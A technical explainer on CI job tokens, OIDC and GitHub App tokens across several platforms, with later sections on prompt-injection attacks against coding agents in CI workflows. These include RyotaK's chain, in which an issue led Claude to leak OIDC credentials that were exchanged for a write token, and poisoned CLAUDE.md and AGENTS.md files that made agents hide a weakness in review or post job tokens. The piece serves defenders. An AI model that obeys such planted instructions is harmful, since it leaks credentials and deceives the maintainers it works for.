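In GitLab, a project is a repository together with its issues and settings, and a pipeline is one run of the project's CI jobs. GitLab creates a token for each job and supplies it in the variable `CI_JOB_TOKEN`. According to GitLab's *CI/CD job token*, the token has the same access level as the user who triggered the pipeline, for example by pushing a commit or starting the job by hand. It works with fewer GitLab features than that user's personal access token. If the pipeline runs on a schedule, the token has the access level of the schedule's owner, who may not be online at the time.

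The token can fetch code, publish packages, and create releases. It can read merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) and their comments but can't add to them. The list of features it works with doesn't include issues, so the octo/widgets triage agent would need a second credential, such as a stored project access token, to label issues on GitLab.

By default, a job can't use its token to push code. A maintainer can allow this for the project's own jobs, and those pushes don't start new pipelines, much as on GitHub. The token stops working when the job finishes. Newer tokens also contain an expiry time, set to the job's time limit plus five minutes.

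### The allowlist and fine-grained permissions

A GitHub job token can't change other repositories, but a GitLab job token can be used across projects. Each GitLab project therefore has an allowlist of the projects and groups whose job tokens can access it. A new project's list contains only the project itself. In *Job Token Allowlist Migration*, GitLab announced that enforcement would become the default in version 18.0, released in 2025. Administrators of self-managed GitLab servers can still let individual projects turn it off.

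Adding a group to the allowlist adds all its projects, including any created later. Public projects also let jobs from projects outside the list fetch code, packages and artifacts, unless the maintainers restrict those features to project members.

GitLab used to let a project restrict where its own jobs could use their tokens. Version 18.0 removed that setting, and GitLab's *Disable limit CI_JOB_TOKEN scope* acknowledged that this widened access. The octo/widgets team now depends on every other project's allowlist to confine its agent's token.

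Until recently, a job that passed the allowlist could do anything that its user and the token's feature list allowed. A GitLab design proposal, *Low-Privilege CI Job Tokens* (alexbuijs, 2024), argued that this violated least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. It also warned that jobs could unintentionally gain access when GitLab added API functions.

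The proposal's remedy was fine-grained permissions. GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for job tokens is now GA* (2025) announced their general availability in version 18.3. For example, a maintainer can now let another project's jobs read packages but not the source code. A request succeeds only if the allowlist, the fine-grained permissions and the user's role all permit it.

Maintainers have to turn on fine-grained permissions, and an allowlist entry without them still works the old way. Because the permissions belong to allowlist entries, they probably don't restrict what a job can do in its own project.

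### The same job, started by two people

Suppose octo has moved to GitLab and also has a private project called billing. The allowlist for billing includes widgets, without fine-grained permissions. Maria is an administrator who can access everything. Tom is a junior developer who belongs only to widgets. The widgets maintainers have let jobs push code, but only people with the Maintainer role or higher can push to the main branch.

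| What the job tries to do | Started by Maria | Started by Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the widgets code | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read a source file in billing | Succeeds | Fails |
| Push to the main branch of widgets | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read a source file in billing after its maintainers limit widgets to reading packages | Fails | Fails |

For an ordinary script, the difference is mostly an inconvenience. A job that worked when Maria tested it gives Tom a "not found" error. For a coding agent, the difference determines what a stranger could steal. If the agent reads a malicious issue in a job that Maria started, the stranger's instructions could make it copy the billing code, which it couldn't reach in a job that Tom started. A reviewer wouldn't see this difference in the pipeline file, because it depends on Maria's and Tom's membership of another project.

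Scheduled jobs make the problem worse. If Maria sets up a nightly triage run, the agent reads text from strangers every night while running with her permissions. The team can avoid this by making a GitLab service account the owner of the schedule and giving that account access only to widgets.

Because GitLab job tokens inherit a user's permissions, it is also more damaging when GitLab runs a job as the wrong user. In June 2024, GitLab (2024) fixed a flaw that could let an attacker trigger a pipeline as another user, and rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. GitLab found no evidence of abuse on the servers it manages. When GitLab fixed a similar flaw that September, The Hacker News (2024) counted it as the fourth in about a year. Vulners' *CVE-2026-4868* describes a later flaw that could make some of GitLab's AI workflows run as another user. An attacker would usually gain less from such a flaw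 on a platform where the token's permissions don't depend on who triggered the job.

### Identity tokens on GitLab

GitLab issues OIDC tokens, which it calls ID tokens, for access to outside services. On GitHub, any program in a job with `id-token: write` can request a token for any service, but GitLab requires the pipeline file to name each ID token and its audience in advance (GitLab, *OpenID Connect (OIDC) Authentication Using ID Tokens*). If the triage job declares only a token for the language model, a misled agent has no AWS token to take and shouldn't be able to request one.

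GitLab's ID tokens can last longer than GitHub's. They last as long as the job's time limit, or five minutes if none is specified. If a job finishes before its token expires, a thief could still exchange a copy of the token.

An ID token also includes the user's name and access level. For projects on GitLab.com, AWS can check the access level, so a trust policy could accept a deployment job only if a maintainer started it. For projects on a company's own GitLab server, AWS can check only the subject claim.

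GitLab also protects old trust policies from reused project paths. If a token's subject contains a path that a different project once used, GitLab does not issue the token until somebody switches the subject to a permanent ID. GitHub instead puts ID numbers in the token subjects of new repositories.

### CircleCI and the 2023 breach

CircleCI builds code that its customers keep on other sites, such as GitHub and Bitbucket. Its jobs rely heavily on stored secrets to access other services. Customers can group shared secrets in a context, a named set that they can restrict to particular projects.

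CircleCI's incident report (2023) describes how an intruder stole secrets from this store without attacking any job. On 16 December 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop and stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The engineer was allowed to create access tokens for CircleCI's production systems, so the intruder could reach those systems too. On 22 December, the intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder took the encryption keys from a running process.

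A customer reported suspicious GitHub activity on 29 December. On 4 January, 13 days after the theft, CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. CircleCI replaced their GitHub tokens itself, which took about a week. Customers had to replace their other keys, and some may have had dozens.

Fewer than five customers had reported unauthorized access to other services when the report came out. The real number may be higher, because CircleCI couldn't see what happened at those services.

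Narrow job permissions and ephemeral runners wouldn't have prevented this theft, because the secrets were in CircleCI's own systems. CircleCI advised customers to use OIDC where they could, so they would store fewer long-lived keys. OIDC still requires customers to trust the CI company. An intruder who stole CircleCI's OIDC signing key could probably impersonate any customer's jobs until CircleCI replaced the key.

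CircleCI puts OIDC tokens in the job's environment variables. The basic token's subject contains the organization, the project and the user. Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets, says the user is whoever triggered the job. The user's permissions don't carry over to the cloud. CircleCI recommends a newer version of the token for policies that need to check the repository or branch.

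CircleCI's default tokens have a separate issuer for each organization, according to the pkg.go.dev documentation of a program that reads them. If octo makes the common mistake of leaving the subject condition out of its AWS policy, the policy therefore admits only octo's own projects, not those of every CircleCI customer. That protection disappears if octo uses CircleCI's *OIDC tokens with custom claims* feature to request tokens from the issuer that all customers share.

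### Buildkite and Semaphore

Buildkite coordinates jobs, but its customers often supply the machines. Buildkite's "agent" is the program that runs jobs, not a coding agent. This program registers with Buildkite using a long-lived agent token, and each job gets its own job token, which lasts until the job finishes.

A Buildkite job can use this token to upload artifacts, add notes to the build's page and perform other tasks within Buildkite. It needs a different credential to access the code repository or a cloud account, and that credential may already be on the machine. The job can also request an OIDC token through Buildkite's command-line program.

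The job token is still risky because a job can use it to add steps to the running build. A misled coding agent might add a step that runs on a machine with more powerful credentials, if the team allows both agent jobs and jobs that need those credentials to run there.

Semaphore, another CI service, automatically gives every job an OIDC token. According to Semaphore's *OIDC Tokens*, the token's audience is the customer's organization rather than the service receiving the token. If a customer sets up both AWS and a package registry to accept that audience, either service could use a job's token to authenticate to the other. On GitHub and GitLab, using a separate audience for each service prevents this.

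### The platforms compared

| | GitHub Actions | GitLab | CircleCI | Buildkite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority the job has | The GitHub App that Actions installs | The user who started the pipeline | Whoever owns the stored credentials | The job itself, within Buildkite |
| What sets its scope | The permissions block and the trigger | The user's role and project settings | The stored credentials and the contexts that supply them | Buildkite's fixed limits on the job token |
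| What it can reach beyond the project | Public data | Other projects that admit both the user and the job | Anything the stored credentials allow | Nothing outside Buildkite with the job token |
| When it ends | When the job ends, or after 24 hours on a longer job | When the job ends | When somebody revokes the credential or it expires | When the job ends |
| Which OIDC token the job can get | One for any audience, if the job has `id-token: write` | Those listed in the pipeline file | A default token, or one with a chosen audience | One the job requests from Buildkite |

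The first four CircleCI entries describe stored secrets, so they don't measure the same thing as the job tokens in the other columns.

### Authority from a person or from a file

GitLab's approach has an advantage when people can edit the pipeline file. Tom can change the file on his own branch, but a job he starts still can't read billing. If the company takes away Maria's administrator role, her jobs lose the access that came with it, and nobody has to search through old workflow files. On GitHub, anyone who can push a workflow can declare more permissions in it, up to GitHub's limits, so the declaration is only as reliable as the team's control over who can change the file.

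A declared permission can match the task. Labelling issues requires the same access whoever starts the job, and a reviewer can check that access before the agent runs. GitLab's proposal *Extend CI_JOB_TOKEN scopes per job* would put such declarations in the pipeline file. The proposal argues that project settings are too broad, because they cover the whole pipeline, and are visible only to maintainers.

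GitLab surveyed 11 people and held some interviews for *Configuring fine-grained permissions for job tokens*, and participants preferred to set permissions through GitLab's website or API. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but keeping permissions in project settings is safer for coding agents in one respect, because an agent can't give itself more access by editing a file in the repository.

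GitLab's own coding agents use a token that represents both the person who started the agent and a service account with the Developer role, as GitLab's *Composite identity* describes. The agent gets the more restrictive of the two roles, so an agent started by an administrator works as a developer. It can access a project only if both the person and the service account can. GitLab also names the person as the author of any merge request the agent creates, so that a company can stop people from approving code they asked for.

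This is better than giving an agent Maria's full authority, but the benefit depends on how widely the company uses the service account. GitLab adds the service account for its built-in agents to every project that has them turned on. If octo turns them on in both widgets and billing, an agent that Maria starts in widgets can still read billing. Scheduled agents have no human user, so only the service account's role limits them.

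An agent with its own narrow account can also have too little access. Cursor, a coding tool whose agents can run in the cloud, pushes code to GitLab.com through a bot that belongs to a single project, and the pipeline then runs as that bot. In *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the pipeline failed. A reply attributed the failure to GitLab's check of the triggering user's access when a pipeline includes files from another project. A team can fix this by running the agent's pipelines as a service account that can read only the two projects involved. Running them as an administrator would also work, but it is much less safe.

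## GitHub App tokens as the identity of bots and coding agents

Cursor's agents use their own bot account on GitLab. On GitHub, an agent usually gets its own identity from a GitHub App, the same kind of identity that the job token uses. The octo/widgets team can register an App, choose its permissions and install it on the repositories where the agent works. It can also install someone else's App, such as Anthropic's App for Claude, which can give a job write access to the code even when the workflow file allows only reading.

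### How an App gets a token

When the team registers an App, it creates a private key, and GitHub keeps the matching public key. A program that wants to act as the App then goes through these steps:

1. It writes a short statement in the JWT format, containing the App's ID, the current time and an expiry time. According to GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, the expiry time can be at most ten minutes ahead.
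2. It signs the statement with the private key.
3. It sends the statement to GitHub and names the installation it wants to act for, such as octo's.
4. GitHub checks the signature and returns an installation token, which expires after one hour.

The program can request a token with less access than the App has by listing up to 500 repositories and the permissions it needs. If it leaves out both lists, the token covers every repository in the installation and has all the App's permissions. For example, octo might install its App on 40 repositories with write access to code and issues. A triage job needs only `issues: write` on widgets, so the program can request a token that can't change code or reach the other 39 repositories.

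Narrowing limits the damage from a stolen token, but it doesn't help if somebody steals the private key. The thief can then request full tokens for all 40 repositories until the team deletes the key. Many teams keep the key as a secret in the repository, which brings back the risk of a stored credential. It is safer to keep the key in a separate service that gives each job a narrow token.

### App tokens, job tokens and personal tokens

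| | Job token | Token from the team's own App | Personal access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the job ends, or 24 hours on a longer job | One hour | Until its expiry date, if it has one, or until somebody revokes it |
| What it can change | One repository | Any repository in the installation, unless the request narrows it | Any repository the token covers |
| Whose name appears on the work | GitHub's Actions bot | The App | The person |
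| Whether its events start workflows | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |

An App token can remain valid after the job that uses it ends. If the triage job requests one at 12:00 and finishes at 12:05, a thief could use a copy for another 55 minutes unless the job revokes the token. A personal access token usually lasts much longer, and it makes the agent's work look like the token owner's. According to GitHub, an automation using a personal token may also break when the token's owner loses access, whereas an App doesn't depend on any one employee.

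Teams often choose a coding agent's token based on the last row of the table. If tests don't run on Claude's commits, Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* tells users to stop passing the job token so that the action uses the Claude App instead. The tests then start without anyone's approval.

A workflow also can't call Claude by posting a comment with its job token, because that comment won't start another workflow. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a copy of Anthropic's help page, suggests using a personal access token, which acts as a regular user, or a separate App token. With a personal token, the comment appears to Claude's action to come from a person with write access, even though a program posted it. If that program copies text from strangers into its comments, the check on who may start Claude no longer keeps those strangers out.

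### The 2026 token format

On 27 April 2026, GitHub began changing the format of installation tokens, including job tokens. The new tokens are about 520 characters long, up from 40, and contain the App's ID and a JWT signed by GitHub. GitHub made the change to issue tokens more quickly and reliably under heavy load (GitHub, 2026). It planned to switch all Apps to the new format by late June, except on GitHub Enterprise Server, which keeps the old one.

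The new format can break programs that recognise tokens by their length, though it doesn't give a token more access. Suppose a script checks the triage agent's comments for leaked tokens by looking for `ghs_` followed by 36 letters and digits. It will miss a new token, which has an underscore after the App's ID. GitHub (2026) recommends a broader pattern and provides a temporary request header for testing programs with either format.

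### How the Claude action gets write access

Anthropic holds the private key of the Claude App, so its customers don't have to store one. When a workflow uses the Claude Code action without supplying a GitHub token, the action requests an OIDC token from GitHub and sends it to Anthropic's service. The service checks which repository the job belongs to and returns an installation token for the Claude App. According to *Security*, a copy of Anthropic's security guide for the action, the installation token is short-lived and covers only that repository.

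The token's permissions don't come from the workflow file. The security researcher RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, gives the permissions block from the workflow that Anthropic's setup created by default, and describes what the exchanged token could do:

| | Job token, limited by the permissions block | Claude App token, after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read | Write |
| Issues | Read | Write |
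| Pull requests | Read | Write |
| Workflow files | Read, as part of the code | Write |

The job could push code through `id-token: write`, because an owner had installed the Claude App and Anthropic's service accepted the job's identity. A reviewer who saw `contents: read` would reasonably conclude that the job couldn't push code.

The reviewer also has to check the App's permissions to find the agent's real authority. Owners who install the Claude App grant it 13 permissions, eight of which allow both reading and writing. The Claude Code action relies on only three, for code, issues and pull requests. Anthropic uses the same App for its other GitHub features, and GitHub doesn't let an owner accept only some of an App's permissions. If Anthropic later adds a permission, an existing installation doesn't get it until the owner approves it.

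A team that wants to grant less can create its own App with the three permissions, but the agent can still write to the code. The team is then responsible for the App's private key.

The exchange creates a problem for the octo/widgets triage job, which uses `id-token: write` to reach the language model. If the Claude App is also installed on the repository, a program in that job could probably request an App token, even if the workflow passes the action a narrower token. A stored API key might then be safer for triage.

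### RyotaK's findings

RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found a way for a stranger to reach the Claude App token. Anthropic's action refused users without write access but let through any account whose name ended in `[bot]`, the suffix GitHub gives to Apps. Its developers apparently assumed that only an administrator could bring an App into a repository.

However, anyone can register an App, and GitHub lets an App open issues and pull requests in any public repository, even one where it isn't installed. An attacker could therefore register an App, use it to open an issue, and pass the check without any access to the repository.

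The action's interactive mode, in which somebody mentions @claude, had a second check that the account belonged to a person. Its automation mode, in which the workflow supplies the instructions, didn't. In that mode, the attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker's App opened an issue containing a prompt injection, and Claude's job started.
2. The issue misled Claude into reading its environment variables, which included the address and bearer credential for requesting OIDC tokens.
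3. Claude copied them into the issue, where the attacker could read them.
4. The attacker requested an OIDC token, exchanged it with Anthropic's service and received an installation token that could write to the code.

Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository. An attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it. Projects that pinned the action to an earlier commit would have kept running the old code, so RyotaK's claim that every repository using the action would have been compromised is too strong.

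RyotaK also found a route that didn't need an App. Anthropic's example triage workflow, which many projects copied, set `allowed_non_write_users` to `"*"`, which let anyone start the job. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky but suggested it could suit a job with only the `issues: write` permission.

RyotaK disagrees. A job with that permission can edit other people's issues and also has the key for calling Claude. At the time, the action published a summary of Claude's work on a public page, so a misled agent could also leak the job token there.

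With that token, an attacker could edit an issue in which a maintainer had mentioned @claude, after the workflow started but before Claude read the issue. Claude would then treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's request, and the job it was running in could obtain the Claude App token. Together, the two workflows gave a stranger write access to the code, although neither workflow's permissions block allowed it.

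This second attack was probably harder to carry out than the first. The stolen job token stopped working when the triage job ended, and Anthropic's own triage workflow gave Claude only five minutes, so the attacker had little time to catch a maintainer's request. They could try again by opening more issues, since each would start a job with a new token, but somebody might have noticed.

### The fixes and what they leave open

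RyotaK reported the problem with App accounts on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. He reported the risky workflow on 17 January, and further fixes followed until April. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains fixes for the reported weaknesses:

| Weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Any App could start Claude in automation mode | The action rejects bots unless the maintainers have listed them |
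| Claude could read the credentials for requesting OIDC tokens | Claude Code tries to remove secrets from the environment of the programs it starts |
| Anyone could read the summary of Claude's work | The action no longer publishes it by default |
| An attacker could change an issue before Claude read it | The action ignores issues and comments that somebody edited after the trigger |
| Claude could use a command for viewing issues to send data elsewhere | A wrapper around the command accepts only an issue number |

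Anthropic gave the vulnerabilities a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800.

Maintainers can still reopen the first gap by setting `allowed_bots` to `'*'`, which lets any App start the job because the action doesn't check the permissions of bots on the list. OpenAI also lets maintainers admit trusted bots to its Codex action.

Anthropic and RyotaK still disagree about letting outsiders start Claude. *Security* allows it for jobs with very few permissions and requires maintainers to supply a GitHub token themselves. It recommends the job token over a personal one because an attacker might use repeated prompt injections to recover a permanent token piece by piece. Maintainers can also limit how often Claude calls a script, which GitHub's permissions can't do. For example, they can allow only two label changes per run.

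RyotaK advises against the setting even in a job with few permissions, but the octo/widgets team can't follow that advice without giving up its public triage agent, which has to accept text from outsiders. By June RyotaK had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's controls on running commands, which is a good reason for the team not to rely on those controls alone. If the team splits the workflow into two jobs, it should keep both `id-token: write` and the write permission on issues out of the agent's job.

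### What attackers actually used

According to The Hacker News, RyotaK carried out the full attack only in his own test repositories. The publication found no public sign that anyone had used the App route against a real project, and nobody has reported a malicious change to Anthropic's action from this attack.

He does say that attackers exploited variants of the risky workflow setup before he published, and his timeline lists the Cline attack of 17 February. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* adds that the unauthorized Cline release installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 developers' systems. An injected issue title most likely led to the theft of Cline's npm token. Both outlets state this as fact, but Cline's own account of the incident doesn't confirm it. The theft didn't involve the Claude App token.

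### What Copilot may push and approve

GitHub puts tighter limits on its own agent, Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent). By default, only people with write access can give it a task, and it never receives comments from anyone else. It can push to only one branch, either a new one for the task or the branch of the pull request where somebody mentioned it. A permissions block can't restrict pushes to one branch, because `contents: write` applies to the whole repository.

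GitHub doesn't let Copilot run git commands directly against the repository or approve or merge pull requests, so a person has to do the merging. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply a required approval for it. If Maria asks for a fix and octo/widgets requires one approval, Tom or somebody else has to give it. Without this rule, Maria could get code nobody else had reviewed into the library by having Copilot write it and then approving it herself.

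By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access approves them. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) offers this option to teams that want test results sooner, but warns that workflows may have access to secrets. A team that skips approval should check which credentials its test jobs receive, because Copilot may have changed the code those jobs run.

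Copilot can also start work on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub then treats whoever set up the automation as the requester, so that person can't approve the result. Maintainers choose which tools the automation can use. It ignores events from people without write access unless maintainers change that setting.

### Names and signatures on an agent's work

Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author. GitHub signs each commit, and the commit message links to a log of the session. An administrator who finds a bad change can therefore identify the agent and the person who requested the work, and see what the agent did.

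Developers can also assign issues to Claude and Codex, which GitHub made available as agents in February with the same limits as Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Each has its own App, "anthropic code agent" for Claude and "openai code agent" for Codex. Their actions appear in the audit log, but the Apps don't appear in the account's list of installed Apps, so an administrator who checks only that list could miss an agent that can push code.

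Since June, GitHub has also scanned code from these agents for vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and leaked secrets (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). These scans help reviewers, but they don't show whether anyone wanted the change.

Attribution is less consistent when a team runs an agent through its own workflow. By default, the Claude Code action doesn't sign its commits. If the team turns signing on, the action can create commits through GitHub's API, and GitHub marks them as verified work of the App. The action can also sign with a stored SSH key, but GitHub then attributes the commits to the key's owner, so Claude's work looks like that person's verified work.

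A verified commit from the App doesn't prove that Claude wrote it, because someone who stole an installation token could probably use the same API to create commits that are also marked as verified.

The action normally pushes Claude's changes to a new branch and leaves a link for a person to open the pull request. That person becomes its author and can't approve it. But if Tom asks for the change and Maria opens the pull request, Tom's approval would presumably count. Using a new branch is also only the action's normal behaviour, so a thief with the App token could push to other branches unless the repository's branch rules prevented it. The thief could probably approve pull requests too.

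The Codex action has no App of its own and uses the permissions of the job it runs in. In an example from October 2025, OpenAI gives the agent's job only `contents: read`, so Codex can't push or approve anything. A second job posts the review with its own job token. The comment appears under the name of GitHub's Actions bot, so readers can't tell from the account name that a model wrote it.

A later example from OpenAI is less careful. It gives the agent's job write permission on pull requests, which that job doesn't need because the other job still posts the comment. The posting job has no permissions block, so it uses the repository's default permissions and would probably fail if that default is restricted.

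## What happens when a coding agent runs inside the job

The extra write permission in OpenAI's later example does no harm until someone gets the agent to misuse it. On a public repository, a stranger can try that by writing an issue or pull request.

### From an issue to a credential

Suppose the octo/widgets team still runs triage as one job, with `issues: write` and the model provider's API key stored as a secret. An attack would go like this:

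1. A stranger opens an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report. It also contains instructions for the agent, perhaps in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but keeps in the raw text.
2. The workflow copies the issue into the model's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions.
3. The model takes the stranger's instructions as part of its task and asks to use a tool, such as a shell command or a request to GitHub.
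4. The agent's software runs the tool with the job's credentials.
5. The result leaves the job as a comment, an edited issue, a commit or a message to an outside server.

The stranger never needs to hold a credential, because GitHub accepts the agent's requests with the job's own valid token.

Splitting the job in two, as suggested earlier, takes the write permission away from the agent. But the second job still acts on a file the agent wrote, and the stranger may have influenced its contents. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of attack, which they call Prompt-to-Script, where the stranger's text changes the model's answer and a later script uses that answer without checking it. They distinguish it from Prompt-to-Agent, where the text steers the agent's own tools.

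Google's example workflow for scheduled triage had the second problem. Its script checked that the labels Gemini chose were on the permitted list but didn't check the issue number, so a malicious issue could make the script relabel a different issue or pull request. People had copied the example, or something close to it, into more than 100 other workflows before Google fixed it.

A template from GitHub had a worse flaw. It asked a model to summarise each new issue and pasted the summary straight into a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted string early, and the shell would run whatever came next. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but that didn't change existing copies, of which Wang and colleagues found 93.

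For octo/widgets, the second job should take the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, check the label against the list, and treat the comment as plain data. An agent that chooses the wrong label can then only mislabel the issue it was given.

### How many workflows are open to this

Wang and colleagues built a program that traces strangers' text through a workflow file, into a prompt and on to any later script. They ran it on the 13,392 workflows they had collected from 10,792 repositories, and it raised 519 alerts. They reviewed every alert by hand and considered 496 exploitable, which is 3.7% of the workflows. These were in 440 repositories, or about 4% of those sampled.

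The program had found a path for strangers' text in 881 workflows, but 362 of those had an effective check on who could start the model. The workflow's own maintainers had written the check in only 56 of the 362. The rest relied on a check built into the action, but only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions in the study let a maintainer control who may call them.

The differences between actions are large. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives these shares:

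| Action | Checks who starts it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google's Gemini CLI | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| OpenAI's Codex | Yes, by default | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Yes, by default | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The built-in checks probably explain much of this. But about four-fifths of the confirmed cases involve ordinary scripts that use a model's output without checking it, rather than agent jobs, because `ai-inference` normally just sends text to a model and returns the answer. Only 103 of the 496 cases let a stranger steer an agent directly, while 419 involved a later script (26 had both problems).

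The method may also partly explain the low figure for Claude. The program looks for text that the workflow copies into the prompt, so it can miss issues that Claude fetches with its own tools. Wang and colleagues recommend that the workflow pass only the issue number and let the agent read the issue through a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads it. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman found that once strangers could start Claude, he could almost always get it to leak a privileged job token, even when it had fetched the text itself.

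Wang and colleagues privately reported 85 of the previously unknown cases and had received 26 replies by the time they published. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. OpenAI and Google had only acknowledged theirs, though Google changed its workflow.

### Why 3.7% is not an attack rate

The 3.7% figure is the share of workflows with an opening. It doesn't measure how often strangers try to use one, or how often the model follows their instructions. Some of the openings may not work in practice, because a secret is missing or the workflow always fails. The potential damage also varies widely. OpenAI's own labelling workflow counts as vulnerable, but its second job does little more than apply labels.

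*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides better evidence on actual attempts. It searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the maintainers' own triage, review or CI agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow first. In one attack from July 2026, an issue in Google's Gemini CLI repository told the duplicate-checking agent to encode the job token and copy it to where a later step might print it.

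The researchers then tested the 43 attacks on five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model followed the instructions in eight of them (19%). HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese summary of the study, reports that the other four models followed none. The small model also followed none once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. Removing comments is a simple defence, but it doesn't stop visible instructions, such as the issue title that exposed Cline.

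The search also didn't look for visible instructions, so it missed attacks that use them. Most of the 142.7 million items were probably in repositories where no agent would read them. A popular project with a public triage agent should expect a much higher rate than one in 3.3 million.

Two-thirds of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found in these items wasn't hostile. Projects had written it in HTML comments to coordinate their own agents. Ten of the projects had notes recording that somebody had approved a change or bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note, which is enough to deceive an agent that trusts it.

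### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested what happens when the text reaches the agent. Their framework, GitInject, creates a real GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack, checks what the agent did and deletes the repository. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs each.

Not every attack suits every workflow, which left 23 combinations. The attack succeeded with at least one model in 15 of them: three of seven for Claude, all five for Codex, five of eight for Gemini and two of three for Cline. These counts don't rank the products, because two of the Codex attacks worked only with gpt-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model.

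The models mattered less than where the instructions came from. This table leaves out Cline and an attack that only wastes money:

| Model | Attacks in the text of a pull request or issue | Attacks in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
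| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

On GitHub, each attack on a given model either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. With so few runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, by the researchers' calculation.

### Instructions that arrive with the code

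Coding agents look in a project for a file of standing instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude, `AGENTS.md` for Codex or `GEMINI.md` for Gemini. Maintainers use the file to explain how to run the tests or which style to follow, and the agent's software loads it as guidance from the project's owners.

When a workflow fetches a pull request, it also fetches the contributor's version of this file, so the contributor can write instructions for the agent that will review their work. This is hard for the model to detect because the software presents the contributor's file as the owners' own.

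In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness in how it compared tokens, along with an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude didn't report the weakness in its review, but it did when the file was absent. The attack used no credential or shell, so a narrower permissions block wouldn't have stopped it.

Other tests checked whether the agent would leak credentials. By default, `actions/checkout` saves the job token on the runner's disk. When Codex ran with gpt-4o-mini, it followed a request in the pull request's description to find the token and post it in a comment. Newer models refused that request, but GPT-5 carried it out when it came from `AGENTS.md`. Two of the Claude models did the same with `CLAUDE.md`.

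Gemini's software keeps the provider's API key away from the programs it starts, but an agent following `GEMINI.md` recovered the key from the parent process. The same request in a pull request's description failed with all three Gemini models. This was the more lasting loss, because the key doesn't expire with the job. (The paper is inconsistent about Gemini's job token. It describes a workflow that doesn't save the token, then reports that the agent recovered it from the runner's temporary folder.)

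The researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The versions that used a configuration file worked in all five runs on both sites.

### What the simulators missed

Researchers usually test agents in simulators, which imitate the tools instead of running them. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with real runs of the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of these worked on GitHub:

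| Simulator | Real attacks it missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 |

The simulated machine had no saved job token, so when an agent obeyed the attacker and looked for one, it found nothing and the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it didn't reproduce the sandbox and network limits that stopped some attacks on the real runner.

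InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the real result more often than AgentDojo did (80% of the time against 74%), but only because they predicted failure every time and most attacks do fail. The comparison also puts all three at a disadvantage, because none was designed to imitate a CI runner and six of the ten attack tasks depended on files or settings that only a real runner has.

Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. The idea, which came from a language model, was to hide instructions in a test's error message so that Claude would move a release tag while fixing the failure. This worked five times from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needed.

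### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks:

| Defence | Review tasks still done | Attacks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the job token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Take away shell commands the agent could misuse | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
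| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
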